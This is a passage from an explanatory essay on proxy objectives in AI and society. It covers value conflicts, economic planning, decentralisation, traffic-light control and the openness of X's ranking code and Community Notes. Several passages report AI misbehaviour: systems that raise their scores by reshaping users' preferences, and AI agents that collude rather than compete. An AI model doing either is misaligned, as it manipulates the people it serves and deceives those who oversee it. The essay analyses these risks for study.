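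The system still has to act, and Eckersley admits that none of the options is ideal. It could do nothing, choose at random, or ask a person unless one action is clearly more likely to be best. If it instead averaged several possible utility functions and maximised the average, it would have an ordinary utility function again. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others.

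The theorem is sound, but its scope is limited. Some philosophers accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one, and they can have a consistent objective. Eckersley replies that designers would be irresponsible to adopt such a view while people disagree about it so much. That disagreement is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a consistent objective is impossible. Many systems also never have to compare populations of different sizes. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between values such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but the paper's theorems don't cover them.

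### Preferences that change

A system can also change the preferences it is scored on. Suppose a video service can keep showing a user documentaries or gradually get her to enjoy celebrity gossip:

| What the service does | Value by her original preferences | Value by her later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps showing documentaries | 6 | 6 |
| Moves her to gossip | 3 | 9 |

She originally preferred documentaries but later came to prefer gossip, and averaging the two preferences gives a tie. Even with perfect data on her wishes, the designer would still have to decide which of them count.

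*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning so that a person's reward function can change in response to what the system does. A system optimised for people's future preferences can score higher by making those preferences easier to satisfy. The paper argues that common methods for training recommender systems and reward models can reward this influence, and can also reward "lock-in", where the system scores higher by keeping preferences as they are.

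Freezing preferences at the start is therefore not an obvious remedy. A good music teacher changes what pupils enjoy, and most are later glad of it. But later approval can't be the whole test, because a manipulative system could produce it too. Telling good influence from bad requires a judgement about how people should change, which their preferences at any one moment don't supply.

### What a planner would need to know

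Economic planning is an attempt to write an objective for a whole society. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that economists had misunderstood the task because nobody has all the relevant information. It is scattered among people who each know a little, such as the shipper who knows which vessels are sailing half empty. If someone had all of it and a given system of preferences, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic.

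Hayek thought that much of this knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices convey some of it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why the price rose. Hayek concluded that society should leave decisions largely to the person on the spot.

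Computers have weakened part of this argument, since a shipping company can now track every vessel and a retailer can record every sale as it happens. But they can't collect all the relevant knowledge, because some of it emerges only when people face a choice, and people may hide what they know. Prices also coordinate less of the economy than Hayek's example suggests. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that most people in modern economies work inside organisations, where managers direct much of what they do.

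### Computing the plan

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), examines whether planners could calculate the best plan if they somehow obtained all the information. It considers the method of Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician who helped invent linear programming. In this method, the planners give each product a weight, then maximise the weighted total output within limits on labour, materials and machines.

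With *n* products and *m* constraints, the best guarantee Shalizi cites for solving such a problem to within an error of *ε* is a number of steps proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

If the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of products, the time grows as *n*^3.5. Solving the problem for a thousand times as many products therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

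By one count, the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983. Commercial software in 2012 could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the planners must treat the same product in different places as different variables. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion variables, and computing one plan would take about a thousand years on Shalizi's assumption.

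Critics replied that a plan need not be perfect. In Shalizi's formula, however, accuracy has little effect on computing time. Allowing an error of one part in a hundred instead of one in a million only cuts the time from a thousand years to about 330. Other algorithms reach a rough answer faster, so the critics' reply is stronger if people would accept a plan well short of the best.

In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi also answers critics who cited the computer scientist Paul Cockshott, whose method takes time roughly proportional to the number of products. The method is fast because it leaves out the hard part, which is choosing how much of each product to make and how to make it. Once somebody has made those choices, it adds up the resources required.

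A better reply is that computers and algorithms have improved. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published an algorithm for linear programming whose time grows more slowly than *n*^2.4. The table shows how much the exponent matters, keeping Shalizi's assumption of one second for 12 million variables:

| Time grows as | With 1,000 locations | With 1,000,000 locations |
|---|---|---|
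| *n*^3.5 | 1,000 years | 32 trillion years |
| *n*^2.4 | 6 months | 8 million years |
| *n*² | 12 days | 32,000 years |
| *n* | 17 minutes | 12 days |

These figures ignore differences in how long each step takes, which can make an algorithm with a better exponent slower in practice. A large data centre has far more than a thousand times the power of a 2012 desktop, but Shalizi points out that it is hard to divide a planning problem among many processors when everything competes for the same labour. Even so, a thousand years is no longer a safe estimate. Shalizi expected the range of feasible plans to grow with computing power, and never claimed that planning was impossible in principle.

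Real economies are also harder to optimise than the formula implies. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, and fixed costs like this make the calculation a type of problem for which no fast general method is known. They also undermine the standard proofs that markets are efficient.

### Choosing what to maximise

The second difficulty is choosing how much weight to give each good, such as deciding how many towels a packet of nappies is worth. Faster computers don't help with this. Kantorovich avoided the question by fixing the proportions of goods in advance and maximising the total, but somebody then has to choose the proportions. A firm can maximise profit, but Shalizi argues that profit makes no sense as a goal for a whole economy, because profits are claims on goods that others produce, and an economy can't benefit from claims on itself.

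No one could form genuine preferences about billions of combinations of product and place. Citizens could vote on summaries, such as more housing and fewer cars, but officials would still have to fill in the details, and those choices also depend on values. A dictator would face the same problem alone. People may also dislike a plan they voted for once they see the results, so planners need continuing feedback. Shalizi thinks markets provide this feedback better than any alternative yet proposed.

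Markets don't solve the second difficulty, though. They respond to what people will pay, which depends on how much money they have. If a rich man offers £10 for a loaf to feed his ducks and a hungry woman has only £2, he gets it. The market gives more weight to his wishes than to hers, although nobody voted for those weights. More equal incomes would make prices a better guide to need, but deciding how equal incomes should be is another choice about values.

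More capable AI systems will probably keep reducing the first of these two difficulties. They may also help people understand the consequences of different weights, but when people disagree about the weights themselves, there is no correct answer to calculate.

### Aligned with an operator or with society

A system that does what its operator wants may still be bad for everyone else. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society, including everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. A better description of Mark's wishes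 would help only in the first case.

Economists sometimes describe society's goals with a social welfare function. One version is the sum of everybody's utility, and another is the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose three people would have utilities of 10, 10 and 1 under one policy and 6, 6 and 6 under another. The first policy has the higher sum, 21 against 18, but the second is better by the other measure because the worst-off person has 6 instead of 1. Korinek and Balwit say that maximising the sum can lead to an outcome where some people could be made better off without making anyone worse off. That is wrong for a fixed population, because any such improvement would raise the sum.

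Since people disagree, Korinek and Balwit define social alignment by what people broadly agree on. This gives a partial ordering, like Eckersley's. Ann, Bob and Cai don't agree on how to rank any two of the three projects, but they might all prefer any of them to wasting the money. A system that respected this preference would build something, though their agreement wouldn't determine what. Human rights similarly protect some things firmly while leaving much else open.

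Disagreement is therefore less of an obstacle to a complete cost function than it seems. The function's best-scoring outcome has to be good, but the function doesn't have to rank the clinic against the park correctly if no correct ranking exists. People who disagree about most policies can still agree that a month-long blackout would be terrible. But a designer could leave out something that everyone cares about.

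People who disagree about a choice need a legitimate way to make it, and Korinek and Balwit see this as a task for governance. They expect larger groups to agree on less. For example, a company's AI system might serve its workers, shareholders and suppliers well by taking customers from a rival, whose workers would judge the system's success differently.

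## Decentralisation

If people can't agree on what a society should maximise, they could let many people pursue their own objectives instead. This is one reason to decentralise, but decentralisation can mean either delegation or pluralism. Under delegation, many actors pursue the same objective, as when a school authority lets forty head teachers run their schools as they like and then ranks them all by test scores. Under pluralism, the actors have different objectives. One school might specialise in music and another in science, with parents choosing between them.

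Delegation can help a system pursue its objective but does not change that objective. If the test omits the ability to work with other people, all forty head teachers have the same reason to neglect it. Only pluralism addresses an incomplete cost function, because some schools may attend to a feature that the others miss.

### Traffic lights that control themselves

Engineers have tested delegation on traffic lights. Most cities run their lights on repeating cycles that a central office works out in advance for typical traffic, because no known method can find the best plan for a large city in real time. Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, point out that actual traffic never exactly matches the typical pattern. They designed a system in which each junction controls its own lights, using sensors on the roads leading to it.

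Their optimising rule gives each street a priority equal to the number of cars it could clear divided by the time this would take, and turns the light green for the street with the highest priority. They simulated a junction of two main streets and two side streets, where only one street could have a green light at a time and each change of lights took five seconds. A main street could clear one car a second, and a side street one every two seconds. A side street's priority could therefore never exceed 0.5, however long its queue. Twelve cars on a main street need 12 seconds of green and at most 10 seconds for changing the lights there and back, so a main street with at least that many cars has a priority of at least 12/22, or about 0.55, and always gets the green light ahead of a side street.

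In light traffic this rule produced shorter queues than a fixed two-minute cycle. Once traffic passed about 60% of the junction's theoretical capacity, the side streets got too little green time and their queues grew out of control.

Lämmer and Helbing therefore added a stabilising rule that serves any street whose queue passes a threshold. The threshold falls the longer the street goes unserved. For a side street in the simulation, it was about six cars after two minutes, three cars after two and a half minutes, and zero after three minutes. Used alone, this rule kept the queues under control but always did worse than the fixed cycle. The combined system follows the optimising rule until a queue passes its threshold, and it did better than the fixed cycle at every level of traffic.

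Good local rules can also fail when junctions affect each other. Lämmer and Helbing linked two junctions, each using a rule that is optimal and stable for a single junction. Each junction kept its light green for an empty street while the other held back the cars that could have used it. The queues grew without limit, although either junction alone could have handled the same amount of traffic. The combined system prevented the queues from growing this way.

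On a simulated grid of 81 junctions, the combined system again had shorter queues than fixed cycles, but the fixed cycles were uncoordinated and so a weak baseline. Helbing and Lammer later ran a harder test, comparing the system with a modern adaptive controller with green waves in a simulation of central Dresden. According to Our World's *Green Idea*, buses and trams spent 56% less time at red lights and pedestrians waited 36% less. TU Dresden's *Fußball statt Schach* (2009) reports that cars crossed the area 9% faster.

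An outside team got a more modest result in *Adaptive traffic signal control for real-world scenarios in agent-based transport simulations* (Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel, 2019), which adapted the method to realistic junctions and simulated 33,000 commuters around the German city of Cottbus. The method cut total delay by just over 35% compared with fixed signals, but shortened the average trip by only 20 seconds, from 13 minutes 24 seconds. More conventional signals, which adjust the length of each green phase but keep the order fixed, cut delay by 32%. Most of the benefit therefore came from responding to current traffic, which does not require junctions to choose their own order.

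In *Economics 2.0*, Helbing (2013) compares lights that use only the optimising rule to selfish people, and lights that also prevent long queues to people who consider their neighbours. He argues that economies of considerate people could largely regulate themselves. The traffic results are weak evidence for this, because traffic lights have no interests of their own. Engineers wrote both rules, gave every junction the same goal, and made the value judgements, such as counting each bus or tram in Dresden as fifteen cars. If they had left pedestrians out of the goal, every junction would have had the same omission.

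### Delegating the method

The writer Dan Davies recommends delegation as a way to avoid Goodhart's law altogether. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he argues that the law applies when managers steer by something that merely correlates with what they want. A vaccination programme that aims to reduce smallpox cases directly targets the outcome it wants. Davies notes that Goodhart did not oppose targets and advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting.

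Following the management theorist Stafford Beer, Davies says managers should tell a unit what to produce and what resources it may use, then let it choose the method. A manager who worries about Goodhart's law is probably micromanaging, and staff who game the measures are often working around the damage micromanagement causes.

This advice works best when the output is easy to specify. It suited waits for surgery, where the British government set a limit and left much of the method to hospitals. But the hospital that cancelled follow-up eye appointments was also free to choose its method. Davies would say, correctly, that the government had specified the wrong output, just as he says that "teaching to the test" means testing the wrong thing. But specifying the right output is the original problem. Even the number of smallpox cases is not quite a direct measure. A commenter on Davies's post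 objected that officials can count only the cases they detect, so they could lower the figure by testing fewer people.

Davies accepts that hardly anyone can hand work to a completely trustworthy unit. He suggests that everyone else should use several overlapping measures, replace them regularly, and investigate bad results before punishing anyone. This makes gaming less rewarding, and a unit that games one measure may still score badly on another.

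### The case for different objectives

Supporters of pluralism make four main arguments for it. Local people know things that a central authority does not, as Hayek argued in his work on prices. Different people make different mistakes, which may partly cancel out. People who dislike one arrangement can leave for another. And when an arrangement fails, it harms only the people within it.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected much of the evidence for local control. In the 1970s reformers wanted to merge the many small police departments in American cities, expecting large ones to be more efficient. Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found no case in which a large centralised one did better. Small towns could monitor their police more easily, and dissatisfied residents could move or have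 their town hire a different provider. Centralisation did help with radio systems and crime laboratories, as areas were more efficient when only a few organisations ran them.

Ostrom studied shared resources such as fisheries, forests and groundwater. Each user gains by taking more, but if everyone does so the resource runs out. Ostrom found many communities that had prevented this by writing and enforcing their own rules, although economists had often assumed that only private ownership or government control could do so. In laboratory experiments, anonymous participants took too much when they could not communicate. They took less once they could talk, even though nothing bound them to what they said.

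Ostrom's cases do not show that people can do without higher authorities. Water companies and cities on the California coast pumped so much groundwater that seawater began to seep in. They negotiated with each other, but also went to court and asked the state legislature and the voters to create a special water district. Ostrom called such arrangements polycentric, meaning they have many formally independent centres of decision-making, which may compete, cooperate or turn to a central body to settle disputes.

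In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that proxies which make different mistakes can balance each other. Separate circuits in the brain drive an animal to eat, drink and mate. Each drive is a proxy for evolutionary success, and the animal does better when the drives balance each other than when one takes over, as in addiction. The commentary recommends that AI systems, too, should have different objectives and ways of working.

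The comparison with the brain has a weakness. One of ten companies may prosper by ruining the rest, whereas an animal's drives share one body, so natural selection acts against any drive that ruins the others.

Kurth-Nelson and colleagues also warn against too much contact. They cite experiments in which groups did worse when members saw each other's answers too freely, and better when they worked alone before combining their solutions. Ostrom's subjects did better when they could talk, but their task was different. They knew what they wanted and needed to agree on limits, whereas people looking for an unknown answer lose useful variety when they copy each other.

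### Ten operators, one blind spot

Suppose ten hospital groups each treat a tenth of a country's patients. If each group writes its own targets, each has an independent 10% chance of overlooking follow-up appointments. If all ten use one national set of targets, whoever writes it has the same 10% chance of overlooking those appointments.

| | One shared set of targets | Ten independent sets |
|---|---|---|
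| Average share of patients affected | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that all ten groups overlook follow-ups | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Chance that at least five do | 10% | 0.16% |
| Chance that at least one does | 10% | 65% |

Dividing a national hospital group into ten doesn't reduce its risks if all ten share the same targets. Independent targets make a nationwide failure extremely unlikely, but they reduce the average number of patients affected only if someone responds to the differences between groups. Patients might move to a group that schedules follow-ups, or inspectors might notice that one group's patients are losing their sight while others' are not. If all ten groups made the same mistake, there would be no better group to move to or compare with.

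Most real operators are neither identical nor independent. If the errors in *n* measurements each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation *ρ*, the error in their average has variance *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*. Adding measurements shrinks only the second term. In the earlier hiring example, averaging ten tests with independent errors would raise the expected ability of the best-scoring of 1,000 applicants from 2.3 to 3.1. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, ten tests would raise it to only 2.60. A thousand tests would raise it to 2.65, about the same as two tests with independent errors.

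AI systems from different companies may be more alike than they look. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Ten organisations that each bought a different leading model might therefore get far fewer than ten independent opinions.

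### Buterin's proposals for AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has made some of the best-known proposals for decentralised AI development. He calls his approach d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (CryptoSlate, *Vitalik Buterin champions decentralized defense against AI risks*). He wants developers to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as secure software and better ventilation against airborne disease, so that safety depends less on central control of AI. He compares this to living among mountains, where small communities can defend themselves, rather than on an open steppe, where the strongest army conquers everyone.

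In a later essay, *Balance of power*, Buterin worries about governments, corporations and mobs. According to a summary published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, he argues that economies of scale now concentrate power faster than natural limits disperse it, so people have to spread it deliberately. One of his methods is adversarial interoperability (ForkLog, *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*), which means building products that connect to a dominant company's service without its permission. For example, someone who disliked a social network's ranking algorithm could use another company's ranking and still keep in touch with their friends there.

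This would make the freedom to leave more useful, since people often stay with a platform only because everyone they know is on it. Defensive technology would also help keep damage local. The plan is weaker where the same tool serves both attack and defence. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps the owner fix them and an intruder exploit them, and the intruder needs only one that the owner has missed.

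Other proposals spread out the ownership of computers without necessarily adding objectives. In Fortune (2026), the founders of the Gonka network propose that many organisations contribute chips to a shared, community-governed system for running AI models. The founders have an interest in promoting it, but such a network could make users less dependent on a few large cloud companies. If every computer on it ran the same model, though, it would be delegation, and all users would share that model's blind spots.

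### Harm that crosses boundaries

Local control limits damage only if the effects of each decision stay local. In a 2025 report, Lewis Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, like the two linked junctions. In conflict, their goals clash. In collusion, they cooperate when they should not, as when pricing programs keep prices high. Collusion is a particular problem for pluralism, because ten agents that customers expect to compete may behave like one. Testing each agent separately could miss all three failures.

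People also collectively produce bad results that nobody intends. *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) gives stop-and-go traffic and crowd disasters as examples. In both, everyone is trying to get ahead, and the smooth flow that would suit them best is unstable.

Adding operators can make the outcome worse. Suppose an action earns an operator 1 but causes damage of 3, spread equally over all the operators. A sole operator would bear all the damage, so it would not act. With ten operators, each gains 0.7 from its own action, because it earns 1 and suffers only 0.3 of damage, so all ten act. Each then earns 1 but suffers 3 from the ten actions combined, and ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had acted.

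Ostrom's work partly answers this, since people who share a resource can often agree to limit such damage. They are less likely to do so when the damage falls on people outside the negotiations, such as those downstream or not yet born. Someone then has to impose a limit. The limit may have omissions of its own, but it is easier to write than a complete cost function because it has to cover only harms that cross boundaries. The stabilising rule for traffic lights is one such limit, since it intervenes at a junction only when a queue threatens to block the next one.

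Some harms need only one careless actor. Suppose each of ten laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous experiment to be safe, and one mistake is enough to start an epidemic. Independent judgement raises the risk from 10% to 65% (the bottom row of the hospital table), because the most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

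A different decision rule would reverse the result. If six of the ten laboratories had to approve the experiment, and their errors were independent, the chance of a wrong approval would be about 0.015%. Independent judgement is therefore valuable before a dangerous and irreversible action, provided that no one can act without the others' consent, but this condition takes away the laboratories' freedom to act on their own. Buterin instead proposes making the world better able to withstand the mistake, which would help most with threats that defenders can prepare for.

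### Staying decentralised

Competition can also reduce pluralism, because it selects for a proxy of its own. Just as the least accurate of the three news publishers took over most of the market, one kind of AI company could crowd out the rest. Ten companies might begin with different ideas of what a good assistant does, but if they all need the same users and investors, the survivors may come to resemble each other. Customers' freedom to leave protects them from a bad operator, but it also creates this pressure. That freedom preserves variety only if customers want different things and can tell whether they are getting them.

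Power can also concentrate again in a system that its designers meant to be open. Anyone can join the Bitcoin network, but for years most of its blocks have come from a handful of mining pools, groups of computer owners who combine their computing power. Developing a leading AI model costs far more than mining, and the largest companies can spread that cost over more customers.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026), he warns that restricting access for safety is leaving a few private companies to decide who can work on the most capable systems. He proposes a publicly shared research effort with enough resources to compete with them. This effort would add an independent source of ideas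 only if its researchers could set their own goals, but whoever paid for the computers would have some influence over those goals.

Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* summarises an argument by Chalmers that adding participants does not guarantee more freedom, and that decentralised systems need explicit constitutional limits. The communities Ostrom studied likewise relied on rules about who could use a resource and what happened to those who took too much. A society that wanted ten independent AI developers would need an authority able to block mergers, investigate collusion and stop any developer from imposing serious risks on everyone else. That authority would need enough power to restrain the largest developer, and the other developers would have to trust it not to favour its own idea of what AI should do.

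## Open source

People can check a system without trusting its owner if the owner publishes how it works. The owner might publish the scoring rule (what counts and by how much) or the code that applies it. If the system contains an AI model, the owner might also release the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can run and change it.

Suppose a school authority uses an AI model to mark pupils' essays and ranks schools by their average mark. If it publishes this rule, a parent can see that art doesn't count and can argue that essay marks are a poor way to judge a school. But the rule may not mention that the program skips absent pupils, which rewards a school for keeping weak pupils at home on test day. A parent would have to read the code to find that out. They couldn't tell from the code that the model prefers long essays. A researcher with the weights could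 test for this by padding a thousand essays with empty sentences and, if the marks rose, could retrain the model to ignore length.

| What the owner publishes | Finding an omitted feature | Contesting the proxy | Building a version with another objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Easy, if the rule lists everything that counts | Easy | Possible on paper, but needs data to try out |
| Code | Also reveals gaps in how the program applies the rule | Easy only if the code includes the values it runs with | Possible with data and somewhere to run it |
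| Model weights | Possible by testing the model | Hard, because the weights are not a readable list of what the model rewards | Possible by retraining |

### X's ranking code

Twitter, now X, first published its ranking code in March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said anyone would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The algorithm multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction, such as a like or a reply, by a point value and adds up the results. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing called the release highly redacted, but a file published with it gave point values, with a reply worth 27 times as much as a like.

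Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. For a political insult, the chances are 2% and 1%. If a like is worth one point and a reply is worth 27, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.027, or about 0.13, and the insult scores 0.02 + 0.27, or 0.29. The insult ranks higher, although the user is five times more likely to like the photo. Anyone who knows the point values can do this calculation and object to the result.

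The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. It had labels for whether an author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. These alarmed many readers, but their presence in the code doesn't show that they affected ranking. The technology executive Anil Dash told Fortune (2023) that the explanation was probably boring.

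Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined a larger version of the code that X released in September 2025. Because it had about 615,000 lines, they started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. They found 13 places where the working code depended on something X had withheld, including the ranking model and the real point values. The published code set all 30 point values to zero, so every post would score zero. Readers could see which reactions the system predicted, but not which of them raised a post's score.

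The boosts for paying subscribers no longer ran, though the ranking model still received an author's paid status as an input. The code also let X's language model, Grok, label posts as spam, low quality or "slop", without defining those terms. Grok could also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label didn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict that. They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the feed no longer used, so a less careful auditor could have criticised X for things it had stopped doing.

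Reading code is also a poor way to find out what a model has learned. A comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) points out that nobody at X needs to write a rule favouring anger if the model has learned that anger gets reactions. A month before Twitter published any code, Milli and colleagues found by surveying users that its ranking favoured angry political posts. Code can help explain such a result, but researchers still need data on what users see. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, called the 2023 release "transparency theater", partly because of the changes Musk was making to the interface outsiders used to get Twitter's data.

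X published a rewritten system in January 2026 but left out the point values "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, described the code as readable but not runnable. X released the point values on 13 August, and Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as a like. X also began testing a tool that shows users any labels limiting the reach of their posts, according to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026).

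Outsiders can't confirm from the published code that X runs the same code on its servers. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk promised in July to invite independent reviewers to check this. X says it will consider changes that outsiders submit (Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*), but someone who copies the code and changes its objective has no users and no posts to rank. The rival network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds from its posts. DiResta and Kramer's *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (2026) explains that one of them, MySky, lets users look inside their own feed and change it.

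### Community Notes

X is much more open about Community Notes, in which volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Anyone can download the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings. Meta, TikTok and Google have since launched similar systems.

The goal is to show accurate, useful notes. If X used a majority vote as the proxy, the larger political side could decide every dispute. The algorithm therefore looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with each other, an approach known as bridging. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, set out the formula. Each rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful or 0 for not helpful, and the algorithm predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

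*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generous the user is. *f*ᵤ is the user's viewpoint, a position on a single scale, and *f*ₙ measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. What remains, *i*ₙ, is the note's quality score. The algorithm chooses all these values together to fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. It estimates each user's viewpoint from their past ratings, without any political labels, and the scale usually matches political orientation. X shows a note publicly only if its quality score passes a threshold, typically 0.40.

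If the raters' viewpoints are already known, scoring a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings. The line's slope is *f*ₙ, and its height at the middle of the scale, minus the baseline and the raters' generosity, is the quality score. Suppose 900 raters have a viewpoint of −0.5 and 100 have a viewpoint of +0.5. If we ignore the penalty and subtract 0.3 for the baseline and generosity, two notes might score as follows:

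| | Average rating from the 900 | Average rating from the 100 | Average rating overall | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.3 |
| Bridging note | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

The one-sided note is more popular, but only the bridging note passes the threshold. Another thousand favourable ratings from raters at −0.5 would not change the one-sided note's score.

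Agreement is still a proxy for accuracy, so an accurate note that one side dislikes may never appear. By January 2025 volunteers had written 1.85 million notes. About 60% of all ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had passed the threshold, and 88% were waiting for more ratings. Many of those notes may have been bad, so the figures don't show how many good ones the rule holds back.

Selvam and colleagues cite studies finding that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts and increase trust in fact-checking. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, but the team also showed that a coordinated group could manipulate it by rating notes so that its accounts appeared to hold opposing views, then having them all support the same note. In simulations on real data, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could pass the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings.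 None of the notes with scores low enough to count as "not helpful" could. In unusual cases, a rating of "not helpful" raised a note's score because it tilted the line that the algorithm fits to the ratings.

These simulations covered only the core formula. X has other safeguards, such as checks for accounts that rate notes alike, and a bad note that becomes public may attract ratings that take it down.

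Attackers can also try to keep good notes hidden. In another simulation, from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the algorithm published no helpful notes from a targeted side once about 20% of raters worked together against them. Notes from the other side were unaffected. Such an attack would be easier to detect than indiscriminate bad rating, because fewer notes from one side would be published.

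Publishing the ratings helps attackers, who can use them to predict how the algorithm will score a note. But it also let researchers find the weakness, and X has since added a defence. The algorithm now calculates a second score for each note, using only ratings that X asked contributors for, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

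Other researchers have used the open system to propose a different rule. The rule in *Needs More Ratings* (2026) would publish a waiting note if the evidence for it is of a kind the algorithm has accepted before, even if few people have rated it. The paper also states exactly what the rule guarantees, which it says nobody has done for bridging.

### Whether to keep a measure secret

The main objection to publishing a scoring rule is that doing so helps people game it. Four days after X's August release, Hutchinson (2026) passed on advice on how to work within the system in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. X may already be responding to such tactics. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release, says in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the December code includes a label for posts that push people to reply, and that a labelled post gets no credit for replies. He could not confirm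 that X had switched this on.

People still tried to game the ranking after the January release, which left out the point values. One post of tips for creators had more than 350,000 views, though the computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had published. These episodes show that people look for ways to game a ranking whether or not they know the rule, but not whether publishing it makes gaming worse.

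In theory, secrecy can work very well. In the example of the school with 25 teaching hours, the authority might examine only one of two groups of subjects. If the head teacher knows which, he or she gives that group all 25 hours, and the value measured by the goal is 5.0. If the authority chooses by coin toss after the year's teaching is over, spending *t* hours on one group gives an expected score of ½√*t* + ½√(25 − *t*). The head maximises this by giving each group 12.5 hours, which raises the value to 7.1, the highest possible, even though the authority still examines only half of what it cares about.

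This depends on the head being unable to guess. If past papers suggest an 80% chance that the first group will come up, that group gets 23.5 hours and the value falls to 6.1. Subjects the authority would never examine also get no protection. But the authority can publish the full list of subjects and the odds, and keep only the result of the toss secret until the exam, so parents can still object if a subject is missing. X's new check on Community Notes is similar, because the rule is public but raters can't control whom X will ask.

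Economists have also studied when a rater should publish less detail. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026) models a rater who sees an imperfect measure of someone's work and decides how much of it to reveal to buyers, who pay according to what they learn. In the standard case, where more effort makes better results steadily more likely, revealing the exact result gives the strongest incentive to work. If effort is risky, as in research, the rater should group the poor results so that an honest failure reduces the worker's pay by less. If effort mainly prevents extreme results, as in maintenance, the rater should group the best results instead.

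The answer also changes when people can raise the measure without doing anything useful, which economists call window dressing. If results become steadily better or steadily worse evidence of real work as they rise, the best rating system groups together results at one end of the scale. For example, if school scores above 80 mostly reflect drilling, an authority might publish only "80 or above". Schools would then have no reason to drill past 80, but a school that could pass 80 through better teaching would also lose its reward for doing so. People in this model know how the rater will group results, so the model supports vaguer ratings but not a secret formula.

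Secrecy also hides bad proxies. Outsiders can't object to a boost for paying subscribers if they don't know it exists, and the company that benefits has little reason to mention it. The Knight First Amendment Institute accepted that Twitter's 2023 release might help people game the ranking, but argued that this didn't justify secrecy in principle, because platforms can detect gaming and make their algorithms more resistant to it. The case for secrecy is strongest when the public can see the measure and only the timing or the sample is hidden.

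### Open-weight models

Outsiders can run an open-weight model, test it and retrain it for another purpose. El and Zou's experiment and Kwa and colleagues' tests of reward models relied on this access, whereas Højmark and colleagues needed versions of o3 that OpenAI has not publicly released.

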